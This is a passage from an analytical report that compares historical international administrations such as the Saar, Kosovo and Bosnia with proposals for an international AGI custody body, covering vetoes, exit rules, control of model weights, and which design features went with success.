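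Companies raise a further problem because they can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought the entire 23%, whether the United States shared control of major decisions would depend on how the treaty defined a two-thirds majority. If the treaty counted only the votes that members could cast, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. If it required two-thirds of all equity, a proposal would need 66.7 of the 77 available votes. Any group with more than 10.3 could then block it, so the eight other founders would gain a joint veto. The same question would arise at the start, before the project had sold the 23%.

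Intelsat, the model for the plan, avoided this. Under its 1964 agreement, important decisions normally needed a vote total at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share, so the United States could never reach that total alone, however the shares changed.

Under Forethought's proposal, enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto. The treaty could instead exclude the accused state from the vote. Without the United States, 48 points would remain, and a two-thirds majority would require 32. The other founders and countries in good standing would have 25, so they would need another seven from later investors.

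The project's technical safeguards distribute power differently from its votes. The United States could veto a decision to release the model weights, but six founders could decrypt them without it. If each founder's leader could use the kill switch alone, New Zealand would have a veto over the whole project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. It suggests that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would limit the damage from a mistake or a threat, but the other founders could no longer stop the American chips.

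Other plans rely on agreement between two powers. In MIRI's draft, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can block a mid-sized training run. If either does, nobody trains the model, which is the cautious outcome MIRI wants. In the IOCCR plan, by contrast, blocking the collective off-switch leaves the chips running. If ten members had equal votes and needed two-thirds to switch off a violator's chips, the violator and three allies could block the shutdown.

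### Paralysis or absence

Critics usually object that vetoes paralyse a body when it is most needed. Defenders usually reply that great powers would otherwise stay away, and the founding of the UN supports that reply. The United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on a veto in 1945, and an American senator, Tom Connally, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show smaller states that voting down the veto would leave them without a Charter. Every permanent member has stayed in the organisation.

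A veto does not guarantee that a great power will join or stay, though. Most decisions of the League of Nations' Council needed unanimity, so the United States could have blocked them as a member, but the Senate still refused to approve joining. Germany and Japan had the same power to block decisions, and both announced in 1933 that they would leave.

Great powers have also joined bodies where they have no veto over some decisions. None of them can block a vote of the IAEA's board on its own. In 2009, Yukiya Amano won the board's vote for director general by 23 to 11, reaching the required two-thirds of votes cast only because one member abstained. But the great powers give up little to the agency, and it refers serious violations to the Security Council, where they do have a veto.

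The World Trade Organization went further. From 1995, a state that lost a trade dispute could no longer block the ruling on its own. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, so any member could veto an appointment, as in Bosnia. The United States objected to how the judges were interpreting the rules and refused to let new ones replace those whose terms ended. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals.

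Forethought accepts the defence of vetoes almost completely. It assumes that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not settle for less influence. It presents the plan to Washington as a way to entrench American dominance while sharing the cost and securing the chip supply. This may be realistic, but it makes the project a weaker check on the country most likely to misuse it.

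Great powers seem to care most about a veto over punishment and new obligations. Molotov's concession and the IAEA's board suggest they can accept majority decisions on daily work. A custody body could therefore let its leading members veto any expansion of its powers while it ran its data centres by majority vote. Its treaty could name the first director and set a procedure for when members fail to agree on the next. For example, a deputy from a different country could take over with full powers for a year, after which a simple majority would choose between the two leading candidates. Great powers might resist even this, since a hostile director could do them more harm than a hostile High Representative.

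Punishment is harder because, as Acheson objected, taking away a great power's vote does not give anyone the means to coerce it. If chip licences expired and members had to vote to renew them, a state that broke the rules would need the others' support to keep its chips running, and its own veto would not protect it. With Forethought's voting shares, the other members could refuse renewal to the United States only if the threshold were above 52%, which would also let the United States refuse renewal to everyone else. Washington might find that easier to accept than a rule aimed at itself, but either side could then shut down the whole project over an unrelated quarrel.

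## Exit: how an administration ends and to whom it hands over

The founders' arrangements for ending an international administration determine whether a member with a veto can close it or keep it open for decades. The founders may fix a date in advance, list conditions that the territory has to meet, or have the administration leave once the inhabitants have voted on their future and the result has taken effect. If none of this happens in time, the administration may collapse, as the League of Nations' presence in Danzig did on 1 September 1939, when the local Nazi leader ordered the High Commissioner out of the city.

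Closing an administration is a separate task from settling the end state, which is the final status it is meant to hand over to. Either can happen first, and they can be years apart.

| Territory | How the administration ended | When the end state was settled |
|---|---|---|
| Saar | Date and vote | At the end, by the vote of 1935 |
| Danzig | Collapse | In 1920, as a permanent free city, which did not last |
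| West New Guinea | Date | Formally in 1969, six years after the UN left |
| Eastern Slavonia | Date | Before the UN arrived |
| East Timor | Vote, then independence | In August 1999, before the UN took over |
| Kosovo | Still open | Disputed since 2008 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Still open, with conditions for closing | Already a state when the office began |

### Two exits on schedule

The peacemakers of 1919 planned the end of League rule in the Saar in detail. After fifteen years, the inhabitants would choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. Voters had to be over twenty and to have lived in the Saar on the day Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. If Germany won, it would buy back the coal mines from France. But nobody could plan who would govern Germany at the time of the vote.

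Hitler ruled Germany by the time the Saar voted on whether to rejoin it, stay under the League of Nations or join France. The Saar's Social Democrats and Communists disliked League rule but campaigned to keep it. Local Nazis and their allies intimidated opponents, so the League sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers and put people from neutral countries in charge of the polling stations. About 528,000 people voted on 13 January 1935, 98% of those eligible. Just under 91% chose Germany, 9% chose the League and fewer than 1% chose France. Germany took over on 1 March.

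Germany had promised that for one year it would not discriminate against Saarlanders because of their race, religion or language. Jews could leave with their property during that year, but those who remained afterwards had no more protection than Jews elsewhere in Germany. Thousands of Hitler's opponents had already fled, most of them to France.

In administrative terms, the League's exit from the Saar was close to perfect. The League kept to the date, held an honest vote under difficult conditions and removed a cause of conflict between France and Germany. But it also handed a territory of some 800,000 people to a dictatorship. Under the treaty, the League had the final decision on sovereignty and only had to take the vote into account. In practice, it could hardly have kept the Saar against the wishes of nine voters in ten, and France and Britain showed no desire to try.

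The UN's administration of West New Guinea also ended on schedule. Under the agreement of August 1962, the UN took over from the Netherlands on 1 October and handed the territory to Indonesia on 1 May 1963. Indonesia then had until the end of 1969 to let the inhabitants decide whether to stay part of Indonesia. The agreement called for all adults to be eligible to take part, in accordance with international practice. It also called for UN experts to remain after the handover to help prepare the vote, but they never took up this work.

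Fernando Ortiz Sanz, a Bolivian diplomat representing the UN, arrived in West New Guinea in 1968 with a small staff. He suggested one person, one vote in the towns and some form of collective consultation in the interior. Indonesia rejected this and chose 1,026 delegates to speak for about 800,000 people. UN staff watched the selection of roughly a fifth of them. In July and August 1969 the delegates met in eight assemblies, without a secret ballot, and unanimously chose to remain part of Indonesia. The UN General Assembly took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. In 2001 Chakravarthy Narasimhan, a retired UN official who had dealt with the matter, called the process a whitewash.

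In West New Guinea, the UN succeeded in preventing a war between Indonesia and the Netherlands but failed to let the inhabitants decide their future, largely because it gave up control before the vote. In the Saar, the League had held the vote while it still governed and had its own soldiers in the streets. The UN instead handed West New Guinea to Indonesia and relied on Indonesia to organise a vote that might have taken the territory away from it.

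The same applies to AI custody. If the recipient of a model has to prove that it can keep the weights safe, it should do so before the transfer, because afterwards the custody body would have no more power to insist than the UN had in 1969. A harder problem, as in the Saar, is that a government or company that looks trustworthy when the members sign the treaty may have changed completely by the time it receives the model.

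### Kosovo: a mission without an end date

The Security Council left Kosovo's final status open in Resolution 1244 because it could not have agreed on one. It reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and also told the UN to assist a political process to determine Kosovo's future. The mission would run for an initial twelve months and then continue unless the Council decided otherwise.

In 2002 the mission's head, Michael Steiner, introduced a policy called "standards before status". Kosovo would have to make progress in areas such as the rule of law, freedom of movement and the return of refugees before talks on its status could begin. The mission published the full list of standards, covering eight areas, in December 2003 and planned a review for mid-2005.

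The policy gave the UN some leverage, but less than it appeared to. Kosovo's Albanians had no promise that meeting the standards would bring independence. Serbs who opposed independence had reason to hope that Kosovo would fail to meet them. Some of the standards also depended on the status they were supposed to precede, because investors and Serb officials wanted to know which state they would be dealing with.

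In March 2004 broadcasters reported that Serbs had driven Albanian boys to their deaths in a river, a story for which UN investigators later found no evidence. About 50,000 people joined the riots that followed across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, more than 4,000 fled, and rioters damaged or destroyed hundreds of homes and some 30 Serbian Orthodox churches and monasteries.

The UN asked a Norwegian diplomat, Kai Eide, to review its approach. In 2005 he reported that Kosovo's progress on the standards was uneven, and recommended starting talks on status anyway because waiting was unlikely to help. He was probably right about the danger of waiting. But the UN had set conditions and then, after a wave of violence, moved ahead even though they had not been met. Other groups under international administration could conclude that violence might lead the UN to drop its conditions.

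Martti Ahtisaari, who had led the UN's transition mission in Namibia, ran the talks on Kosovo's status. In March 2007 he concluded that Serbia and Kosovo would never agree, and proposed independence under international supervision. Russia would not accept a solution that Serbia rejected, so the plan's supporters gave up on a Security Council resolution that summer. Kosovo's assembly declared independence on 17 February 2008 and promised to carry out Ahtisaari's plan.

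Kosovo then had two international bodies with quite different exits. A group of states that supported independence set up an International Civilian Office to supervise the plan. The group closed it in September 2012, after judging that Kosovo had done enough. Neither Serbia nor Russia belonged to the group, so neither could block the closure. The UN mission, which by then no longer governed, could not close without the Security Council's approval and is still there.

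*Kosovo Briefing*, by the research organisation Security Council Report, describes the mission's open-ended mandate as unique among the peace operations the Council routinely discusses.

Security Council Report also describes how far Council members disagree about closing UNMIK. The United States has pressed hardest to end the mission. During the dispute over Kosovo's tariffs on Serbian goods, which began in 2018, the United States argued, in a statement published by UNMIK, that the mission had achieved its original purpose and that the UN's ordinary country team could do the remaining work. In October 2025, according to the UN summary of the Council's meeting, the American representative again called for a drawdown and said, "There is no security crisis in Kosovo".

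The two governments most concerned disagree just as sharply. In April 2026 Serbia's foreign minister called the mission a "key guarantee of peace", while Kosovo's said its mandate was "completed", according to Global Issues' *Kosovo mission head warns 'mistrust' threatens post-election stability* (2026).

When the Council met again in October, the American deputy ambassador, Tammy Bruce, repeated that the mission should end because Kosovo had changed so much since 1999. Britain asked for a strategic review of the mission's role, tasks and funding. Sufaj's *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026) reported that France fully supported keeping the mission and that China asked the Council to back its work. Russia also wanted the mission to continue, according to Newsmax Balkans' *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026).

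The members' views on Kosovo's independence do not fully explain the split. France recognises Kosovo but still wants the mission to stay. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that France links the mandate to the normalisation of relations between Kosovo and Serbia. Serbia also sees the mission as a sign that Resolution 1244, which refers to Yugoslav sovereignty, remains in force. Closing the mission would therefore be a concession on Kosovo's final status, even if it changed little in practice.

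Members who cannot close a body may still be able to shrink it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approves the budget of the UN mission in Kosovo. In *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements* (2026), the UK government welcomed a proposed cut of 8.6%. Even if the budget were cut by that much every year, halving it would take about eight years.

### Bosnia: from a date to a list of conditions

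The governments that oversee the High Representative's office in Bosnia began with a date. In 2006 they decided to close it in June 2007, and then postponed the closure by a year. In February 2008 they dropped the date and adopted what diplomats call the "5+2 agenda", five objectives for Bosnia's authorities and two further conditions:

- a settlement of who owns state property
- a settlement of who owns military property
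- completion of the arrangements for Brčko, a self-governing district that both of Bosnia's entities had claimed
- stable public finances
- firmer rule of law
- a signed association agreement with the European Union
- a favourable assessment by the overseeing governments that Bosnia complied fully with the Dayton agreement

Bosnia signed the EU agreement within four months, but eighteen years later its politicians had still not settled the property question. The leaders of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb entity, want the office to close, but they also want much of the property for the entity. Politicians who see the office as protection against Serb separatism have little reason to hurry. A condition works as an incentive only if the people who can meet it want the reward more than what they would have to give up.

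The last condition causes a different problem because a favourable assessment is a political judgement, which any influential member can withhold. Outsiders can't check it the way they can check whether a government has signed an agreement. Even if Bosnia settled the property question, the governments that now disagree over who should lead the office might also disagree over whether to close it.

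In October 2026 Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed that Bosnia have one last High Representative, with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). One task is easier to finish than seven, and a deadline would put pressure on everyone. But opponents of the task could wait for the deadline to pass, and if the governments were willing to extend it, it would be no more binding than the date they set in 2006.

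### What happens when members disagree

Every mandate has a default rule that determines whether it lapses or continues if the members cannot agree whether to renew or end it.

Suppose a body decides by majority, and one member also has a veto. That member wants one outcome and all the others want the opposite.

| Default rule | Veto holder wants it open, others want it closed | Veto holder wants it closed, others want it open |
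|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless renewed | Closes: the others do not vote to renew | Closes: the veto holder blocks renewal |
| Continues unless ended | Stays open: the veto holder blocks closure | Stays open: the others do not vote to close |

The default prevails in all four cases because changing it takes both a majority and the veto holder's consent, and the two never want the same outcome. A veto is therefore useful only to a member that prefers the default. Adding veto holders makes the default even harder to change, because each of them must agree.

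A veto in the Security Council can block the renewal of a mandate that expires by default, or the termination of one that continues by default. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia, which had just recognised Taiwan, and the force's mandate ended within days. In 2020 the United States wanted to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran, but only one other member voted in favour, and the United States could not use its veto to keep the embargo in place. In Kosovo, where the mandate continues by default, Russia can veto a resolution to close the mission, and the United States cannot use its own veto to close it. The authorisation in Gaza lapses at the end of 2027 unless the Council acts, so Russia and China, which abstained in 2025, could then block an extension.

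Negotiators can deliberately choose what happens if the UN Security Council fails to agree. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions, and Western governments feared that Russia would veto restoring them. The Council therefore agreed that if a participant in the deal complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Russia and China disputed its legality but could not veto it, and the UN restored the sanctions in September.

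It would be dangerous for a custody body's mandate either to lapse by default or to continue by default. If it lapsed, nobody would have clear authority over the models, and the states hosting the data centres would be best placed to take them. If it continued indefinitely, one powerful member's support could keep the body in place after it had become useless or oppressive. A redundant body with a monopoly on the most capable AI could do far more harm than a redundant mission in Kosovo, which costs money and annoys its hosts.

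A third possible default is that the body continues with fewer powers. If members failed to renew its full mandate, it could still guard the weights and run models already in use, but it could not train new ones. Nobody would get the models by blocking renewal. Members who wanted new models would have a reason to negotiate, but members who wanted training to stop would have a reason not to, so this default is not neutral either.

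### The endings in the AI proposals

Forethought's interim treaty has the most explicit ending. Members must replace it within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. If members dispute whether they have reached it, an expert committee decides. A member that wanted to keep the interim arrangement would have a strong interest in that decision, because if the project reached AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035, but members could wait until 2045 if the committee did not confirm it.

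The draft sets a deadline for replacing the interim arrangement but does not say what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block a replacement. If the interim arrangement then continued, the United States would keep its majority. If it lapsed, the United States would still have half the project's data centres and probably most of its engineers. Either outcome would suit the United States better than the other founders, so they would enter the talks in a weaker position.

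Intelsat had a similar clause, so its interim rules applied until a permanent agreement took effect in 1973, three years later than its founders had planned. The delay did little harm, partly because satellites changed slowly. For an AI body, a default that moved a few percentage points of the vote away from the largest member each year would give that member a reason to agree to permanent terms, although the United States might refuse to join on that basis.

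The proposed organisation for controlling compute (the IOCCR) would give up control gradually, returning compute to states as conditions stabilise. This resembles the UN's staged handover in Eastern Slavonia, and members could pause the process if something went wrong. But somebody would have to judge whether conditions were stable, and governments can disagree about that for a long time, as they have in Bosnia.

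Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions once developers had worked out proper safeguards. Ending them would be simple in one respect, because owners would keep their chips throughout and no custody body would have to return them. But this arrangement would also let the agreement collapse quickly, because a government that abandoned it would only have to send the inspectors home.

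Plan A is by design the least permanent of the four. Introducing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade of work on AI safety that spreads the technology's power widely while "keeping the whole thing reversible". The AI Futures Project lists a supplement to the plan titled "Deal Decline". Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that if the deal collapsed, governments could disable or destroy the compute before either side used it to pull ahead.

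Dealing with the chips would not undo what people had learned. Plan A makes all AI research public, and no government can withdraw a published method. After a collapse, a state would need new chips to race, but it would start with everything its rivals knew. Governments could therefore stop cooperating, but they could not return to where they began.

### Who receives the models

A custody body that closed would have to do something with its models. Its members would have five main choices.

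| Recipient | Who gains most | Whether members can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A successor organisation | Members with the most votes in it | Yes, as long as it alone can decrypt the weights |
| A company, under licence | The company and its home state | In law, but not if the company keeps a copy |
| Every member state | Members with the most chips | No |
| The public | Anyone with enough chips | No |
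| Nobody, because members delete the model | Competitors outside the body | Only by training it again |

Forethought's treaty would let the same two-thirds majority release the weights, pass the intellectual property to a company or declare that a country was no longer in good standing. Members could restore a country's standing the following year but could not recall the weights. It would make more sense to require a larger majority for decisions that nobody can undo, or a second vote after several months so that an honest majority has time to notice a mistake.

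Compute is easier to return than territory because the transfer can be made reversible. If the chips needed regularly renewed licences, members could give a state control of some of them for a year, see how it used them, and then decide whether to renew. The UN could not have done this with West New Guinea, because once Indonesian troops and officials had taken over, a decision to resume the administration would have had little effect without a war.

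Members could also choose the recipients when they founded the body. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out. It makes this point in response to the common view that people should delay long-lasting agreements until they know more about the world AI creates.

For example, suppose two states each have an even chance of winning 90% of the benefits of AGI, with the loser getting 10%. Each state values its share at the square root of its size, so each additional gain matters less than the one before. Without a deal, a state can expect a value of ½(√0.9 + √0.1), or about 0.63. An equal split gives each state √0.5, or about 0.71, so both should sign. Once one state knows it will win, it can expect √0.9, or about 0.95, without a deal, so it will refuse.

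The Saar shows the risk of fixing too much in advance. In 1919 the Allies named the possible recipients but set no test of how they would govern. Members of a custody body could agree on the shares early and still make each handover depend on the recipient's security and conduct at the time. They would have to define those conditions narrowly, because a member that disliked the shares could otherwise use the tests to block the handover, much as the assessment in Bosnia can block closure.

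### Leaving with what

A member may also want to leave while the body carries on. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, which is a serious omission because the treaty would put half the project's chips in the United States.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it resumed its withdrawal, arguing that it needed only one more day of notice, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Three months would be far too short for AI. The best open-weight model trails the frontier by about three months, so by the time a departing member's notice ran out, the lead it hoped to exploit could have disappeared, or it could have built a new one in secret.

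Euratom is a more direct precedent, because it owned material on a departing member's soil. When Britain left, the withdrawal agreement transferred ownership of the special fissile material in the country from Euratom to the companies and other bodies that already had the right to use it. This was sensible because British reactors needed the fuel and Britain had long had nuclear weapons anyway. If a custody body followed the same rule, a departing host would keep the data centres, the outcome the other members would most want to avoid.

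A treaty could instead treat a host's departure as a sale. The host would keep the buildings and the power supply, and the body would remove the chips or let their licences expire, and refund the host's investment. The notice period would have to be long enough to move the chips, perhaps a year, and inspectors would stay at the site throughout. A host that meant to race would ignore these rules, but one that left over money or a change of government might follow them, and a prepared procedure would make its departure less alarming to others.

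Departures could also make the encrypted weights impossible to decrypt. If nine founders each held one part of a key that takes six parts to reconstruct, the remaining members could still decrypt the models after three founders had left. If a fourth left with its part, neither the five remaining founders nor the four that had left could decrypt them alone. The models would stay locked until founders from both groups combined six parts. To avoid this, the body could divide a new key among the remaining founders each time one left, re-encrypt the weights and destroy every copy that the old key could open. It would have to do so before the fourth departure, while six founders were still there to agree.

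## Which design features went with success

Success can be measured by whether an administration ended on schedule, whether war returned, whether the inhabitants came to govern themselves, and whether the settlement lasted. The League of Nations ended its administration of the Saar on schedule but left the inhabitants under Hitler. Which features of an administration seem to have worked depends partly on the measure chosen.

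### Four measures of success

Cambodia and West New Guinea move up or down depending on the measure.

| Measure | Cambodia | West New Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| No return to war | Large-scale civil war ended, though the Khmer Rouge fought on until the late 1990s | No war between Indonesia and the Netherlands, but Papuan separatists took up arms in the 1960s |
| Mandate completed | In part: the UN held the election but did not control the ministries or disarm the factions | Yes, in seven months |
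| Self-government | A free election, then a coup four years later | No: Indonesia chose the delegates who voted |
| Lasting settlement | The peace has lasted, but the power-sharing has not | Accepted by governments, still rejected by many Papuans |

A diplomat who mainly wanted to prevent a war between states would rate West New Guinea above Cambodia, while someone who cared most about self-government would rate Cambodia higher.

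The assessment of the UN's overall record also depends on how success is measured. RAND, an American research institute, compared eight UN-led operations with eight American-led ones in *The UN's Role in Nation-Building* (2005). Seven of the eight places with UN-led operations were at peace in 2004, but only six were democratic. Cambodia had peace without democracy, and the Congo had neither. Eastern Slavonia had no democracy score of its own, so RAND used Croatia's, although the UN mission had no part in governing the rest of Croatia.

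Results also depend on when researchers measure them. Riese, Roehner and Zuercher, in *External Strategies for Post-Conflict Democratization* (2011), report that countries' democracy scores, on a scale from −10 to 10, averaged 3.1 points higher in the five years after a civil war than before it. The gain disappeared over ten years. East Timor was a success when RAND assessed it, but foreign troops had to return in 2006.

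### Studies of many wars

The largest study covers civil wars in general, few of which led to international administration. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis collected data on 129 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 to find out what made peace last. Doyle (2007), in *The John W. Holmes Lecture*, pictures the result as a triangle whose area represents the prospects for peace. Its three sides are:

- hostility, which rises with the number of factions, deaths and refugees
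- local capacity, which is lower in poor and badly damaged countries
- international capacity, meaning the outsiders' legal authority, troops and money

Hostility shrinks the area and capacity of either kind enlarges it, so a stronger mission can partly make up for a poor and divided country. This model explains about 75% of the successes and failures. Doyle attributes the rest to leadership and tactics, though luck or unmeasured causes could also explain it.

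Where former enemies had agreed to share power, more than 78% of settlements lasted with a peace operation and less than 68% lasted without one. Among negotiated settlements overall, 85% lasted with an operation and 88% without, which Doyle explains by the UN's tendency to go to the harder wars. He advises matching the mission to the difficulty of the conflict. Monitoring and assistance were enough in El Salvador, but Eastern Slavonia and East Timor needed well-equipped troops and extensive powers.

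Matanock (2014), in *Governance Delegation Agreements*, matched 15 civil wars that had a UN mission accepted by the host state with 15 similar ones that had no such mission. War returned in four of the cases with a mission and nine of those without one. This is evidence that missions with consent help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of consent, because the comparison group had no such mission.

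Matanock also compared countries that handed over different amounts of authority. In 2003 the Solomon Islands, with fewer than half a million people, let an Australian-led mission of more than 2,000 take charge of policing. The murder rate fell from 17.6 to 4.3 per 100,000 within a year. Papua New Guinea's courts rejected a similar arrangement, so Australian officials there only shared authority with local ones, and murders did not fall in the same way. In Guatemala, a UN-backed commission that worked alongside national prosecutors won convictions in 63.6% of its cases, compared with a single-digit national rate, but it had no clear effect on the murder rate.

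Matanock concludes that shared authority is enough for simple tasks such as prosecuting particular cases, while restoring the rule of law requires full authority. The Solomon Islands also had far more foreign personnel per head than Papua New Guinea, so authority was not the only difference. She could not tell whether the improvement would outlast the mission.

In *Why International Trusteeship Fails*, Lake and Fariss (2014) compared states under trusteeship with similar states that were not, and found no evidence that trusteeship improved public services. Their explanation is that the trustee, the national politicians and the governments behind the mission each pursue their own interests. *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* instead emphasises that outsiders rely on existing institutions, which is why they did well in Germany and Japan and badly in countries that had few to build on.

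The two matched studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Matanock mainly tests effects on war and crime, while Lake and Fariss test effects on public services. A foreign police force can stop killings within a year even if the state it leaves behind cannot run hospitals.

A project that included Riese and her co-authors compared nine interventions in depth. Three of the five places with light missions (Namibia, Macedonia and Mozambique) were stable democracies five years later. Of the four with heavy missions, only East Timor was. A difference at least this large in favour of light missions would arise by chance about 36% of the time, so it is weak evidence that they work better.

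*Costly Democracy* (2013), the project's book, offers a better explanation of success than the size of the mission. It looks at what local leaders would lose by accepting democracy, which it calls adoption costs. A small mission could be enough when these costs were low, but according to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, no amount of intrusion made up for high ones. Zürcher (2011), in *Building Democracy While Building Peace*, found that the costs were low only where democracy was linked to a war for independence or offered a way out of a stalemate. On this view, low adoption costs help explain why both the heavy mission in East Timor and the light one in Namibia succeeded.

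### Comparisons between administrations

*State-building through neotrusteeship* (Howard 2013) compares Kosovo with East Timor. Both were small territories where a foreign force stopped the violence in 1999 before the UN took over. Kosovo received nearly three times as much aid, yet more than a decade later its unemployment rate was above 40%, while East Timor's economy was growing by more than 10% a year. Howard traces many of Kosovo's problems to divided responsibility. The UN was in charge of everything in East Timor, but in Kosovo the UN, its refugee agency, the EU and the OSCE each ran part of the administration, and NATO commanded the troops separately.

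A single command probably helped, but East Timor also had oil and gas, and nobody disputed that it would become independent. Howard acknowledges that a comparison of two cases always has more possible causes than cases.

Caplan's and Chesterman's books also compare administrations in depth rather than statistically. Two of Caplan's four cases ended within three years, and the other two have not ended. Chesterman stressed a contradiction in the method, since outsiders ruled as benevolent autocrats to build democracies.

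### The twelve cases compared

The table below applies the same rules to every case in the first section's table. Wherever possible, the rules use facts from the start of an administration, so that knowledge of how it ended does not influence the coding.

- **Consent:** every party holding the territory had formally accepted the administration, even if under pressure.
- **Agreed end state:** the main parties had signed up to a final status, or to a procedure for deciding it.
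- **Fixed date:** the administration would end on a set date unless members extended it.
- **Adequate force:** the administrator, or troops working with it, could defeat any armed group based in the territory.
- **Great-power agreement:** no great power was withholding a decision the administration needed in order to start.
- **Small territory:** fewer than 1.5 million people lived there.
- **Success:** the administration did its main task and handed over to the intended recipient, and no full-scale war over the territory followed within five years.

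A question mark means that a reasonable person could code the entry differently.

| Case | Consent | Agreed end state | Fixed date | Adequate force | Great-power agreement | Small territory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Danzig | Yes | Yes (?) | No | No | Yes (?) | Yes | Failure |
| Trieste | Yes | Yes (?) | No | No | No | Yes | Failure |
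| West New Guinea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success (?) |
| Namibia (UN Council) | No | No | No (?) | No | No | Yes | Failure |
| Namibia (transition mission) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (?) | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Cambodia | Yes (?) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Success (?) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Yes (?) | Yes (?) | No | Yes | Yes (?) | No | Unfinished |
| Eastern Slavonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
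| Kosovo | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes (?) | No | Unfinished |
| East Timor | Yes | Yes | Yes (?) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success (?) |
| Gaza | Yes (?) | No | Yes | No | Yes (?) | No | Not yet in effect |

Some question marks reflect later events. The Khmer Rouge withdrew its cooperation in Cambodia, and the great powers fell out over Bosnia and Kosovo after helping set up the administrations there. Others concern the rules. The General Assembly gave its council for Namibia a target of independence by June 1968, but the council's mandate did not end then. The Security Council extended the mandate in East Timor twice.

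The most important question marks are for the end state in Danzig, Trieste and Bosnia. The parties had signed the treaties, but Germany still wanted Danzig, Italy and Yugoslavia each wanted Trieste, and many Bosnian Serb leaders never wanted a strong common state. If the rule required sincere acceptance, all three entries would change to "No", and all the successes but none of the other cases would have an agreed end state. But historians tend to judge sincerity by what happened later, so the entries would then partly depend on the outcome.

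### What so few cases can show

A striking pattern in a small number of cases can be weak evidence. Suppose that four of eight administrations had a single command and all four succeeded, while one of the other four did. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this favourable to a single command.

There are 56 ways to choose which five of the eight administrations succeed. Four of these include all four administrations with a single command, since the fifth success can be any of the other four. The probability of this happening by chance is therefore 4/56, or about 0.07. If a historian reclassified one of the four single-command successes as a failure, the probability of a pattern at least as strong would rise to 17/70, or about 0.24. A researcher who tested six features that were irrelevant to success and independent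 of one another would have about a 36% chance of finding at least one that matched success as closely as single command did.

The same test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for Matanock's 30 wars, or 0.14 if differences in either direction count. She describes her result as statistically significant, but that depends on which test is used.

Among the twelve administrations, a fixed date was the feature most strongly associated with success. Excluding Gaza, all six cases with a date succeeded and none of the five without one did. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/462, or about 0.002. But a stricter reader could count West New Guinea, Cambodia and East Timor as failures, which would raise the probability to 0.12.

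Even the lower figure would not show that setting a date causes success. An administration has to end to count as a success here, and one without a date is more likely to continue. Founders also find it easier to set a date when they already know who will take over. If Danzig, Trieste and Bosnia had no agreed end state, the columns for the end state and the date would be identical in all eleven cases, and no statistical method could separate their effects. RAND found in its study of Haiti that the United States and the UN left before democratic institutions had taken hold, which is a reason to doubt that dates help in themselves.

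Case selection is another problem. States tend to attempt an administration when they expect it to work, so the table leaves out places where they never tried. RAND found that UN-led operations had a better record than American-led ones, but also that the UN usually worked in less demanding circumstances. Doyle found that the UN goes to the harder civil wars, but he compared those wars with ones that had no peace operation, so the two findings are compatible.

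The twelve cases may also be too different to belong in one table. *Exploring the Effective Authority of International Administrations from the League of Nations* (Lemay-Hebert, 2017) argues that the Saar, Danzig and West New Guinea were "drastically different" from Kosovo and East Timor in the authority their administrators exerted on the ground. Removing those three older cases would leave only nine, including Gaza. The cases are not independent of one another either. Vieira de Mello, for example, briefly ran the UN mission in Kosovo before he took over in East Timor.

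### Ranking the features

The ranking below relies more on close comparisons, such as the same territory before and after a change, than on counts across the table of cases. Three of the ranked features come from the wider studies and are not covered in the table.

| Feature | Strength of support | Can designers choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of whoever holds the territory | Strong | Mostly not |
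| An end state the parties accept | Fairly strong | Partly |
| Great-power agreement | Fairly strong | Mostly not |
| Independent means to do the main task | Moderate | Yes |
| Adequate force | Moderate for security, weak for finishing | Yes, if members will pay |
| A single command | Weak | Yes |
| A small territory | Weak | No |
| A fixed date | Weak, despite the close match | Yes |
| Full governing powers | Contradictory | Yes, if the host agrees |

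Consent ranks first because of Namibia. South Africa held the territory in both 1967 and 1989, and the UN's goal both times was independence. The council the UN set up in 1967 lacked South Africa's consent and achieved almost nothing on the ground. The 1989 transition mission had that consent and finished within a year. Other things had changed, including the wider deal over Angola, but no other pair of cases is so closely matched. Consent does not guarantee success, since Danzig and Trieste also had formal consent.

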